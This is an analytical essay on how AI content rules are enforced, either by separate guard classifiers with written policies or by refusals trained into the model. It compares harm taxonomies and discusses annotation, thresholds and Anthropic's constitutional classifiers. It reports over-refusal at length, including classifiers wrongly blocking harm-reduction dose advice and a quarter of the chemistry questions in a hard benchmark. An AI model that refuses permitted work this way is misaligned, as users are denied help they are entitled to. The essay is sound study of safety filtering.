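# Written classifier policies and learned refusals: which content rules for AI can be inspected, contested and changed

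## Two places to keep a content rule: a separate filter or the model itself

A content rule states which requests an AI system should decline and which it may answer. Companies that run chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), have such rules for weapons, drugs, self-harm, hate speech and other subjects. A company can enforce a rule in two ways, and OpenAI and Anthropic use both. It can train the model that writes the answers to refuse, or it can write the rule into a policy document and have a separate model check messages and answers against it.

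A separate filter's policy is a text document that people can read, quote in a complaint and edit, whereas a refusal trained into the model exists only as a pattern in a neural network. People often argue that this makes the separate filter more accountable, but whether it does depends on how each arrangement works.

### How a language model comes to refuse

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the input and on the network's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, used in the calculation. The developer sets the weights by training the network on a very large body of text, and then on conversations in which it acts as an assistant. Nobody writes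 the weights by hand, and no single weight represents a rule about drugs.

Safety training is the part of this process that deals with harmful requests. The developer gives the model examples of such requests with suitable replies, or lets the model produce replies and scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the preferred replies more probable. A refusal that results from this training is called a learned refusal. The model generates "Sorry, I can't help with that" token by token, through the same calculation that would otherwise have produced an answer.

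The refusal boundary is the line between the requests a model answers and those it refuses. The developer may have had a clear idea of where that line should be, but no document records where it actually is. To find it, someone has to send the model requests and see which ones it refuses.

### What a guard classifier does

A guard classifier is a separate model that reads a prompt or a response and decides whether it breaks a content rule. Like the main model, it is usually a neural network, often a small language model, but it only returns verdicts. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison of such classifiers in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a system with a classifier on each side of the main model. The user's message goes first to an input classifier, which can stop it before the main model does any work. If the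 message passes, the main model writes a reply, which may be a learned refusal. The reply then goes to an output classifier, which can stop it before it reaches the user. The output check is there because an innocent-looking request sometimes leads to a harmful answer. It can slow the product down, since the system may have to hold text back until the check is complete. Some products screen only one side.

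Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page of documentation for software developers, describes a commercial filter of this kind. Several Claude models have classifiers that can decline a request before the model starts its reply or partway through it. The developer's program then receives a refusal marker, usually with a short explanation and the name of the policy area that triggered the classifier: cyber harm, biological harm, help with competing AI models, extraction of the model's reasoning, or a category for everything else. The program can send the same request to another Claude model, which may well answer it. In a billing guide, Anthropic distinguishes these blocks from refusals by the model itself and tells developers that the category field shows which classifier acted. The developer decides whether users see that field.

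A classifier's verdict normally comes from a score. Google built one such classifier, ShieldGemma, on its Gemma 2 language model. According to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of moderation models, ShieldGemma takes a piece of content and a policy definition, asks whether the content violates the policy, and computes the probability that the answer is "Yes" rather than "No". The audit used a threshold of 0.5 and counted anything above it as a violation. Whoever sets the threshold has to balance false positives, which block content the rule allows, against false negatives, which let forbidden content through. A lower threshold catches more forbidden content but also blocks more harmless content.

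False positives can be a large share of all blocks even when the classifier is good, because most messages are harmless. ToxicChat, one of the datasets that Artificial Analysis used, contributed 5,083 messages from real users of a public chatbot, roughly 7% of them toxic. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier blocks 90% of the toxic messages and lets 95% of the others through. It will block about 320 toxic messages and about 236 harmless ones, so more than two in five of its blocks will be mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges in *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* that even a filter aimed only at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons blocks some legitimate requests.

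### A rule about drugs and a question about doses

Suppose a rule forbids help with buying a controlled drug (one whose sale or possession the law restricts) but allows harm-reduction information, advice that makes drug use less dangerous for people who use drugs anyway. Someone who uses such a drug asks how long to wait between doses.

Read carefully, the rule allows an answer, because the message is not about buying and advice on spacing doses is meant to prevent an overdose. The message is still hard for an automatic system to classify, because it shares its subject and much of its vocabulary with messages the rule forbids. If the system blocks it by mistake, the person has to guess how to space the doses.

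A content rule determines whether a system should answer a question, but an answer it correctly allows can still be wrong and unsafe. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tests AI answers to questions like the one in its title about over-the-counter medicines, some of them taken from public Reddit discussions, and notes that wrongly approving a dose could encourage unsafe use.

With a separate filter, the rule is a few lines of text. Artificial Analysis published the sample policy it wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI classifier that receives the policy along with each piece of content it judges. A message violates this policy if it seeks the "synthesis, acquisition, or distribution" of controlled or illegal substances. The policy exempts a "benign mention", which covers sensitive topics raised for education, prevention and some other purposes "without seeking to enable harm". Buying is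 acquisition, so a message asking where to buy the drug is a violation. The question about spacing doses concerns use, which the line on substances omits, although the line on weapons includes it. The exemption for prevention also supports allowing the question. Someone who wanted it blocked would have to argue that spacing doses enables the harm of drug use, but they would know which words in the policy to dispute.

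A rule that the model learns may also be written down. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a model specification, a document in which a developer states how its model should behave. It bars detailed, actionable steps for illicit or harmful activities. For example, the model may give an overview of methamphetamine, its components and its dangers, but not a recipe with quantities, temperatures or durations, whatever the context. The model should also refuse when the user indicates illicit intent, even if it would have given the same information to someone else. But it should translate "is weed legal here? where can i get it?" into German, since the user supplied the words and the translation adds nothing dangerous.

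These passages conflict on the question about doses. Neutral facts about a drug's dangers are allowed, and OpenAI also commits to giving people easy access to safety-critical information in its consumer products. But a person who says they are about to take more of an illegal drug has arguably indicated illicit intent. The better reading is probably that the model should answer with facts about risk and no encouragement. Unlike a filter that only labels text "safe" or "unsafe", a model can also give part of an answer. It can explain why taking more too soon is dangerous and still decline to plan the evening. How it actually responds depends on what it learned from these passages in training.

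### Inspecting, contesting and revising

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives one argument for written policies. The developer supplies the policy while the classifier is running, and so can revise it without training anything. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), whose *SafePyramid* tests classifiers that work this way, hope more broadly that safety criteria become "transparent, inspectable, traceable, and accountable". These terms cover abilities that different people need for different purposes, so the case for written policies is easier to test as three separate claims.

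One argument for a separate filter is that a written policy is easier to inspect. To inspect a rule, an outsider such as a user, researcher or regulator must be able to obtain its text, work out what should happen to a given message, and compare this with what the system does. *Policy Over Purpose* audits how moderation systems handle reclaimed slurs, words of abuse that members of the targeted group now use among themselves. It covers only systems with publicly documented policies. One of them, Llama Guard 3, takes its policy from a public standard, which gives the auditors a "documented norm" to measure behaviour against. ShieldGemma's hate-speech policy forbids racial slurs and permits positive references to a protected group. A reclaimed slur can fall under both clauses, and a reader can discover that ambiguity before running any tests.

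Another claim is that a written policy is easier to contest. To contest a block, the person whose message was blocked must be able to learn that a rule was the reason and which rule it was, argue that the rule does not cover the message or should not exist, and reach somebody who can change the outcome. A written rule helps with the argument but does not give the person anyone to appeal to. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) makes this point about political uses of language models, where contestability requires institutional processes and "clear authority to revise models, thresholds, and label definitions". The category name in Anthropic's refusal message gives people some indication of which rule was involved. It would tell someone with the question about doses little, since no category concerns drugs and the block would probably carry the residual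 label.

The remaining claim is that a written policy is easier to revise. The people responsible for a rule must be able to change it and see that the system's behaviour changes in the cases they meant to affect and stays the same elsewhere. The second check is easy to forget, but a quick edit is not much of an advantage if nobody can tell what else it altered. For example, if a provider decided that advice on spacing doses should be available for every drug, editing one sentence ought to be enough, and questions about buying drugs should be treated as before.

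One of these abilities can exist without the others. A company can publish its policy and offer no appeal. It can also revise the policy so easily that the text an outsider read last month is no longer in force, which makes inspection less useful. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives legibility, actionability and revisability as the criteria for its specification. Legibility and revisability are close to inspection and revision, respectively. Actionability means that staff can use the document to design evaluations, diagnose incidents and make product decisions. None of these criteria requires a way for people to get a wrong refusal reversed.

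### The text of a rule and the behaviour of the system

Critics raise two main objections to the argument for separate filters. First, a guard classifier is also a neural network, so it may not follow the written policy it is meant to apply. Second, developers now also write specifications for a model's learned behaviour, so filters are no longer the only option with written rules that people can read.

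OpenAI says that a traditional classifier, which learns from thousands of labelled examples, "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from the labels. The written rule therefore shapes the classifier's verdicts about as indirectly as a specification shapes a model's learned refusals. Giving the classifier the policy at run time narrows this gap but leaves much of it. Zhang and colleagues gave models a conversation and a policy made up of many rules, and asked which rules the conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. The figure fell to 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, and to 12.9% when the policy also used unfamiliar, invented concepts. Naming the full set is harder than deciding whether to block, so these figures do not mean that half of all blocks are wrong. But the drop to 35.3%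 is relevant to the rule about drugs, because that rule contains an exception.

People can read the specifications that OpenAI and Anthropic have written for their models and point to a particular passage. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* quotes the company as saying that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". But how useful a passage is depends on how closely the trained model follows it. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", usually written to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. It acknowledges that its models depart from the document because training lags behind new versions, training sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour by accident, no training covers every situation, and a model can give the right outputs in training for reasons that fail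 elsewhere.

Under either arrangement, the text of a rule needs to be examined separately from the behaviour of the system that applies it. A classifier's policy fidelity is the degree to which its verdicts match a careful reading of the written policy. If the system refuses the question about doses, the policy may be badly worded, the classifier may have misapplied a well-worded policy, the threshold may be too low, or the message may have passed the filter and triggered a learned refusal in the model. Reading the policy will reveal only the bad wording.

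A filter can also fail to act because nobody switched it on. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) cites the company's own risk report, which disclosed that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on exchanges with contractors for 11 months. Anthropic had both the rule and the classifiers, but reading the rule would not have revealed that the classifiers were off.

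## How harm taxonomies define what is forbidden

The written policy behind a guard classifier is usually a harm taxonomy, a list of named harm categories with a definition for each. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a classifier from Meta, separates the list of categories from the guidelines that define acceptable and unacceptable content in each one. Two companies can both have a category for drugs and still disagree about whether the question on spacing doses is acceptable, because their guidelines differ.

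Where a policy draws the line can matter more than what an image shows. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label the same 62 pairs of images under five policies. The labelers marked none of the images unsafe under the most permissive policy and 59% unsafe under the strictest, which forbids any picture of a kiss. The researchers deliberately made both of these policies odd, so real companies' policies probably differ by less.

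### The parts of a category

The full rule about drugs could look like this illustration, which does not come from any company's policy.

| Part | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Name | Buying controlled drugs |
| Applies to | User messages and model answers, judged separately |
| Definition | Content that seeks or gives help with obtaining a drug whose sale or possession the law restricts, other than through a doctor or pharmacy |
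| Forbidden | Recommending sellers, markets or delivery methods; drafting a message to a seller; advice on deceiving a doctor to get a prescription |
| Allowed | Harm-reduction information, including doses, intervals, interactions and signs of overdose; treatment services; drug law; news, history and fiction that would not help anyone buy |
| Borderline examples | "How long should I wait between doses?" Allowed. "Where can I get strips that test for fentanyl?" Allowed, since the strips are not the drug. "My dealer has gone. How do I find one who doesn't cut it?" Forbidden, although the person is worried about safety. |
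| Severity | Level 0: allowed content. Level 1: general advice on finding a seller; block. Level 2: a named seller, or help with buying for a child; block and send to a human reviewer. |

The definition is enough to classify the question about doses, though the name alone is not. The message about the dealer is harder to classify because it asks for help with buying drugs, which the definition counts against it, but the aim is to avoid contaminated drugs, which the harm-reduction allowance counts in its favor. Someone has to decide which takes priority, and the example records that decision.

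Examples like these matter most to annotators, the people who label content for training and testing. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early moderation classifier. The team found that imprecise instructions force annotators to rely on their own judgment, which produces inconsistent labels that impair the model's training. Annotators also disagree less when different levels of severity have separate labels. For example, a call to kill all members of a group and a claim that they are dishonest can both be hateful, but the first is more severe.

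The "applies to" line is easy to leave out, but a safe question can get an unsafe answer. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from a zoo.

### OpenAI's list in 2022 and now

The 2022 taxonomy had five top-level categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The first three had numbered levels. Sexual content, for example, was divided into S3 (content involving minors), S2 (acts that could be illegal in real life, judged mostly by US law), S1 (other erotic content) and S0 (medical and educational material, which was allowed). The zero levels worked as written exclusions. H0 exempted neutral mentions of a group and hateful statements quoted for commentary, and V0 neutral depictions of violence in context.

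The current list in OpenAI's developer guide has 13 categories. It divides self-harm into general content, stated intent and instructions, and adds two categories for illicit acts. Each definition is a sentence or two long, and some of the old exclusions no longer appear. "Violence" now covers content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, with no exemption for context. In the guide's worked example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence.

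That score is not a mistake, because OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. The list therefore describes what a text or image contains, and each developer still has to write the rule that forbids it. The scores measure confidence, not severity, so a clear but minor threat can score higher than an ambiguous but serious one.

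The 2022 list had no category for drugs or for crime in general. The current "illicit" category covers advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts, with "how to shoplift" as the sample phrase. A message asking where to buy a controlled drug fits by analogy. It is unclear whether the question about doses fits, because taking the drug may be an illicit act, but advice on taking it more safely may or may not count as instruction in how to commit that act.

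### From Llama Guard to a shared standard

Meta's first Llama Guard had six categories, which Inan and colleagues offered as a sample because no standard existed. MLCommons, a non-profit association with members from industry and universities, then set out to develop one. Its first attempt, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), named 13 hazard categories and tested 7 of them. *AILuminate* (2025) presents version 1.0, a chatbot benchmark with 12 categories. Meta switched to the MLCommons scheme. It trained the third Llama Guard on 13 MLCommons hazards and one of its own, abuse of code interpreters, according to Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama Guard 3 8B*. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the text of the same 14 categories for Llama Guard 4.

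| Subject | OpenAI, current | Llama Guard, 2023 | AILuminate 1.0 | Llama Guard 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violence | Depicting death, violence or injury | Encouraging or helping violence | Enabling, encouraging or endorsing violent crime | Enabling, encouraging or excusing violent crime |
| Hate | Hate based on listed traits | Slurs, hateful sentiment, advocating discrimination | Demeaning people for sensitive personal traits | Hate based on listed traits; any negative stereotype |
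| Sexual content | Content meant to arouse | Explicit content; encouraging sex acts | Pornography and erotic chat | Nudity and erotic description |
| Self-harm | Depicting, promoting, intending or instructing | Encouraging or enabling; replies without links to help | Enabling, encouraging or endorsing | Enabling, encouraging or excusing |
| Drugs | Within "illicit" | Illegally producing, transferring or consuming | Unlawfully creating or using | Creating or trafficking |
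| Professional advice | No category | No category | Advice without a disclaimer | All specialised advice |
| Elections | No category | No category | Within professional advice | False information about voting |

Categories with matching names in this table often have different rules. A battle scene in a novel falls under OpenAI's "violence" category, while AILuminate explicitly allows a response to describe violent crime. The 2023 Llama Guard rule prohibited even an entirely supportive reply to someone who mentioned wanting to hurt themselves if the reply contained no link to a health service. The Llama Guard 4 text has no such requirement.

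The wording on drugs affects how the running example is classified. The 2023 text lists consumption and AILuminate lists use, so under either one a classifier could reasonably flag advice on spacing doses as help with illegal use. Llama Guard 4 lists only creation and trafficking, which favours allowing the advice. But the same reading would also favour allowing help with buying drugs for personal use, since that is not trafficking. The policy was surely meant to cover help with buying illegal drugs, and it presents its crimes only as examples. A user who wanted to contest a block would have to argue about what an incomplete list of examples implies.

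AILuminate comes closest to a fully written rule. Most of its categories describe both acceptable and unacceptable responses, and eight principles tell annotators how to handle hard cases. A response may give common knowledge unless the user shows bad intent, but it may not assemble available facts into a plan of action. A character in a story may encourage a bank robbery, but the chatbot itself may not. The standard calls sexual content and specialised advice "contextual" hazards, which a developer can switch off if they do not matter for a product.

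### Specialised advice in three schemes

Specialised advice means advice of the kind people usually get from a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer. In AILuminate a response may give medical, financial, legal or electoral advice if it includes a disclaimer, for instance a suggestion to consult a professional. Llama Guard 4's text forbids specialised financial, medical or legal advice with or without a disclaimer. OpenAI's moderation list has no such category. A literal reading of the three texts gives these verdicts on four possible answers:

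| Answer | AILuminate | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct dose of a painkiller, with a disclaimer | Acceptable | Violation | No category applies |
| The same dose, without a disclaimer | Violation | Violation | No category applies |
| Wrong dose, with a disclaimer | Acceptable | Violation | No category applies |
| Correct polling hours, without a disclaimer | Violation | No violation | No category applies |

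The third answer is the most dangerous, but AILuminate accepts it because annotators must ignore whether advice is true. This makes labelling cheaper and more consistent, since annotators need no medical training, but the resulting label is weak evidence of whether the answer could hurt anyone. Llama Guard 4 can forbid the wrong dose only by also forbidding the right one, and only if a figure printed on every packet counts as "specialised", which the text does not define.

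For the question about doses of a controlled drug, the medical advice category can matter more than the drug category. Under Llama Guard 4's text, an answer about spacing doses may comply with the drug clause but still break the ban on medical advice. The answer would then be blocked for a reason unrelated to the drug's legal status.

Developers who borrow the MLCommons list also change its specialised advice category. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), which trains models on safety rules and example cases, follows the 2024 list but drops this category because it "lacks a clear definition". *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) widens it to harms that reach people through advice of any kind. The same paper argues for a public standard because it makes verdicts comparable across systems. This holds for categories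 that developers adopt unchanged, but two classifiers that both cite MLCommons may apply different rules to medical advice.

### Content on which policies differ

Most of these schemes label content as either safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard, a classifier from the Chinese company Alibaba, adds a middle label for content on which policies differ. Strict operators can block that content and lenient ones can allow it, using the same classifier. The label shows where policies disagree, but operators must rely on someone else's view of which subjects are open to disagreement, and they cannot use the label to write a new rule. *SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, counts Qwen3Guard among classifiers whose labels are largely fixed. SingGuard's default taxonomy has 27 categories and more than 80 finer types of risk, but an operator can replace it with other category names or with full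 rules and exceptions.

NVIDIA released its Aegis classifier in two versions, Permissive and Defensive. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both on rules it extracted from real policy documents. On content from messaging and posting platforms, the Permissive version caught 48.6% of the violations and the Defensive version 70.6%. On legal content, the figures were 15.5% and 36.2%. An operator who chooses between the two versions is making a large policy decision that can't be seen in the category names.

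The schemes' hate categories can treat the same sentence very differently. AILuminate's hate category permits an insulting joke that all estate agents are liars, because it allows responses to demean people for their profession. Under OpenAI's definitions, the joke would be harassment at most, because the hate category protects only listed groups and treats abuse of others, such as chess players, as harassment. The last sentence of Llama Guard 4's hate category bans content that perpetuates negative stereotypes and does not limit the ban to protected groups, so the joke violates it.

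### A list written by a state

China has a national taxonomy of generative AI risks. TC260, its technical committee for cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), numbered TC260-003, on 29 February 2024. That technical document listed 31 risks. A national standard followed, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. A catalogue entry for the standard, *GB/T 45654-2025*, classes it as recommended, not mandatory. The standard is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Providers may still have good reason to follow it, because it supports the registration of such services.

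The national standard also lists 31 risks, in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image and spreading "false and harmful information". Nine concern discrimination, including discrimination by occupation, which would cover estate agents. Five concern commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, including health, reputation and privacy. The last two apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information. They are grossly inaccurate content and content that has no gross error but cannot help the user. A wrong dose with a disclaimer passes in AILuminate but would fall under the first of these, and an evasive answer could fall under the second.

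The body of the standard requires at least 90% of sampled output to be free of all 31 risks. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to elicit illegal or unhealthy content, and it must answer all others. The provider builds one bank of at least 500 questions the model should refuse and another of at least 500 it should answer, then tests the model on at least 300 from each. According to an appendix marked "for reference", the model should refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from the first bank and at most 5% of those from the second.

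The second bank must cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a provider cannot pass by having its model refuse everything political. But the provider must work out which political questions belong in which bank, because the standard does not specify this. No American scheme described here sets a limit on wrongful refusals.

Most of the 31 risks are listed by name only. "Harming the national image" has no definition, exclusions or borderline examples, and four of the five groups end with an open entry for other violations of the same kind. The appendix calls for providers to establish a "basis for differentiation" for identifying each risk, which would contain the usable rule. The standard's transparency section requires providers to tell users about a service's limitations, its models and its use of personal information, but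 does not mention the basis for differentiation. Readers can therefore learn the required refusal percentages but cannot tell whether a given criticism of a government policy is allowed.

### How inspectable the published texts are

Detailed definitions let outsiders find faults without running a test. AILuminate's defamation category forbids damaging falsehoods about living people but allows them about people who have been dead for at least 25 years. Someone who died ten years ago is in neither group. Anyone who reads the definition can see this gap and ask MLCommons to close it.

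A reader learns much less from a category's name than from its full description. Meta's guide shows developers how to give Llama Guard 4 either full descriptions or names alone, such as "S6: Specialized Advice." If given only names, the classifier does not receive the disputed sentence about medical advice, and its verdict depends on what it learned in training. Kang and colleagues reduced more than 150 policy documents to over 400 categories and over 1,000 rules. One rule under "child sexual exploitation" extends the ban to fictional and AI-generated depictions, which a reader could not infer from the name. They also note that "privacy violation" means different things on social media and in a personnel department.

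Two published versions of a definition can differ, which makes it unclear what is forbidden. Meta's guide forbids content that "excuses" violent crime, but the Llama Guard 4 model card hosted by NVIDIA has "endorse" instead. An essay arguing that a killer acted under unbearable pressure might excuse the crime without endorsing it. OpenAI's main guide excludes sex education from its "sexual" category, but the documentation for OpenAI's guardrails tool defines the category as sexually explicit or suggestive content, without that exclusion.

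The most serious omission is the instructions that annotators follow. Markov and colleagues explain that OpenAI held regular sessions on ambiguous cases and then added "numerous examples and clearer definitions" to its labelling instructions. Their paper prints the taxonomy but not the instructions. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), a fact sheet on the current classifier, repeats the short definitions. For details of annotation, it refers readers to a blog post and that 2022 paper, which predates the "illicit" category. MLCommons does publish its guidance for annotators, but it withholds some of its test prompts. In version 1.1, 12,000 of the roughly 24,000 prompts in each language are private, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* This secrecy is easier to defend, because developers could train their models on published test prompts,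 and a reader does not need the prompts to understand the rule.

Someone who wants to know whether advice on spacing doses is forbidden under OpenAI's "illicit" category has only one sentence and the phrase "how to shoplift" to consult. OpenAI's annotators may well have had an instruction about harm reduction, which would have shaped the labels the classifier learned from.

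## Classifiers trained on one fixed policy

A fixed-policy classifier is a guard classifier trained on a single policy. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) write in *CourtGuard* that such classifiers "freeze a snapshot of safety norms", because a new policy has no effect until the developer retrains the classifier.

The policy affects verdicts only indirectly. The developer turns it into guidelines, uses them to produce examples with labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", and trains a model on those examples. The model gives each new message a score. Software then compares the score with a threshold and lets the message through, blocks it or sends it to a reviewer. Each step involves choices that the policy text does not settle.

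### Choosing and labelling real messages

An early choice is which messages to label. When OpenAI built its 2022 classifier, a random sample would have contained very few violations. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. They therefore used the latest version of the classifier to pick messages whose scores indicated a likely violation or were uncertain, and added some random ones. In an experiment, about 40% of the messages selected this way broke a rule, compared with 3.4% of random messages. The method saves a lot of labelling, but it lets old mistakes affect new training. If the classifier scored some kind of violation as clearly harmless, annotators would see that kind only among the random messages.

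Annotators then applied OpenAI's unpublished instructions, and auditors checked samples of their work. The team also trained a separate model on each half of the data and used it to score the other half. Where a model's prediction differed from the label, auditors reviewed some of the mismatched messages. If they judged more than 30% of those labels wrong, annotators relabelled all the mismatched messages. These checks make labels more consistent, but they use the auditors' reading of the policy as the standard.

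Meta used far less data for the first Llama Guard. Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and generated replies with a Llama model. Meta's in-house red team, which usually looks for harmful behaviour in models, labelled the 13,997 prompts and responses. Only 566 of the prompts fell under controlled substances and 89 under self-harm. The researchers kept a quarter of the dataset for evaluation. Llama Guard also receives its category descriptions with each message, but all its training labels came from a single policy.

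That policy forbade helping people to "consume" illegal drugs, which does not settle how to classify the question about spacing doses. The classifier's answer would depend heavily on how the red team had labelled the few similar messages, if any. Inan and colleagues do not claim "perfect coverage" of their policy.

### Rules that annotators add

Annotators also apply unwritten rules. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) infers such rules from the labels alone. It uses a public dataset in which 123 people rated the same 350 conversations between a user and a chatbot. The raters were supposed to judge only whether the chatbot's reply was safe. Safety experts supplied a reference label for each conversation.

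A language model recorded which features each conversation contained, for example a false claim or a chatbot changing the subject. For each rater, an algorithm looked for combinations of features that predicted the label "unsafe". The researchers then compared these combinations with those that predicted the experts' labels.

Some raters misunderstood the task and called safe replies unsafe because the user had said something harmful. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts accepted such replies, but the policy did not clearly cover them, so these objections were not clearly mistakes.

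Labels like these could easily cause a classifier to get the question about doses wrong. A rater who judges the user would mark even a careful answer as unsafe because the user takes an illegal drug. A rater who dislikes follow-up questions would object if the chatbot asked how much the user had already taken, though a drugs worker would probably ask the same question.

The inferred rules are only approximations. In one test, the researchers told one language model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered the difference. For five ordinary language models that labelled conversations about drugs and weapons, the rules predicted 71% to 83% of the labels. The method can identify what a rater objects to but not why. The study did not examine the labels behind any commercial classifier, and detailed guidelines like OpenAI's should leave annotators fewer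 gaps to fill. Replacing people with language models does not remove the problem, since any two of the five models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the conversations.

Developers often settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote. This removes individual misreadings, but also views that a minority holds consistently. For example, raters with a college education objected to a reply that suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice, while raters with less schooling accepted it. A policy on medical advice could support either label, so the classifier would learn whichever one the larger group of raters chose.

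### From labels to a trained model

Training adjusts the model's weights to match the labels, and the model can often match them using shortcuts that have nothing to do with the policy. An early OpenAI model sometimes classified "all immigrants" as hateful. Markov and colleagues traced this to 21 training examples containing the phrase, 17 of them labelled as violations. The model also confidently classified "black women." as hateful, and it gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because much of its hateful training material came from tweets. No policy contained any of these rules, and the annotators may have labelled every example correctly.

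To look for more shortcuts, the team removed words from training examples until the score for hate or another category fell below 0.8. On average, 16 characters out of 722 were enough to keep the score at 0.8 or higher. The researchers estimated that about 97% of these fragments were unsafe, which suggests the model usually responded to the right words. But exceptions usually depend on context. OpenAI's taxonomy allowed quoting a slur in order to criticise it, for example, and a 16-character fragment can contain the slur but seldom the evidence that someone is quoting it for that purpose.

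Fixed classifiers with similar accuracy can also label the same content differently because of small technical choices, according to earlier research cited in *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a classifier that reads its policy at run time. One such choice is the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training. A user whose message the classifiers labeled differently could have received a different verdict under the same policy, with the same training data.

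Developers usually test a classifier on labelled examples kept out of training. Inan and colleagues used a measure that combines how many violations a classifier catches with how many of its flags are correct, where 1 is perfect. On Meta's prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's classifier 0.764. On OpenAI's dataset, OpenAI's classifier was slightly ahead, with 0.856 against 0.847. These scores measure agreement with one set of labels. If annotators share a misreading of the policy, the test labels contain it too, and when a classifier has learned the same misreading, the resulting errors are counted as correct.

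### Generating examples from a constitution

Developers can also have a language model write the training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this with a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. This document is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave.

The constitution they published concerns chemical weapons. The forbidden part covers acquiring, producing and weaponising certain chemicals listed in an international treaty, and evading controls on them. The permitted part is much longer. It includes harmless chemistry, such as the uses of common medicines, and ordinary tasks such as writing a movie review. It also includes making a fake ID, because this classifier is only supposed to detect chemical weapons. For the same reason, it should not flag a request for help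 buying drugs, which another filter or the main model would have to handle.

A language model without safety training writes requests for all these categories, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Software then varies the text, for example by translating or paraphrasing it. The developers add harmless conversations from contractors and train the classifier on the combined set.

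This gives the written text more influence than it has when people label messages. A developer can add a category and generate examples of it straight away. Sharma and colleagues found that including examples from the permitted half of the text improved the classifiers' ability to stop harmful requests by over 40%, probably because the classifiers learned where harmless requests end. Without those examples, a developer has to set a higher threshold to avoid blocking harmless messages, and more harmful ones get through.

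The text still doesn't fully determine how the classifier behaves. The model that writes the examples has to interpret each category, and an odd interpretation could affect thousands of examples. The starting model matters too, since classifiers that Anthropic built on a version of Claude with safety training performed worse than those built on a version without it. The researchers suspect that the safety training had taught the model a different definition of harm, such as one that covers all discussion of explosives.

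Anthropic's input classifier enforces a rule that is missing from the constitution. The prompt around each conversation instructs the classifier to flag any attempt by a user to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. A novelist who explained an invented language to the model would break this rule, though the constitution doesn't mention languages. Readers can discover the mismatch only because the paper also prints the prompt.

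*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI and an Indian university, applies the method to a much wider range of harms. It describes a constitution of 46 files with 2,940 subcategories, and about 1.26 million records for training and testing. For each harmful subcategory, a language model writes pairs of requests that share a subject and vocabulary but differ in intent. A question about setting a fire might appear beside one about how investigators detect arson. Nearly half the records are harmless requests close to such a boundary. These pairs are a sensible way to teach an exception, which the rule about drugs needs. But the subcategories serve mainly to organise the training data. The finished classifier returns only a verdict and a broader category, so a user whose message was blocked would not learn which of the 2,940 definitions it resembled.

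### Refused traffic and added computing

An early prototype of Anthropic's classifiers refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version, which targeted chemical weapons content, led to about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The average does not show the large differences between users. Sharma and colleagues tested the improved classifiers on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The classifiers blocked 3.4% that the main model had not refused. They also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one exam-style benchmark and 26% in a harder one. The researchers attribute the 26% rate to the classifiers' limited understanding of difficult chemistry, and larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes. The constitution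 may also have contributed, since the chemistry it permits is mostly household, school and industrial topics. A chemistry student could not have predicted from the constitution that the classifier would flag about a quarter of the questions in the harder benchmark.

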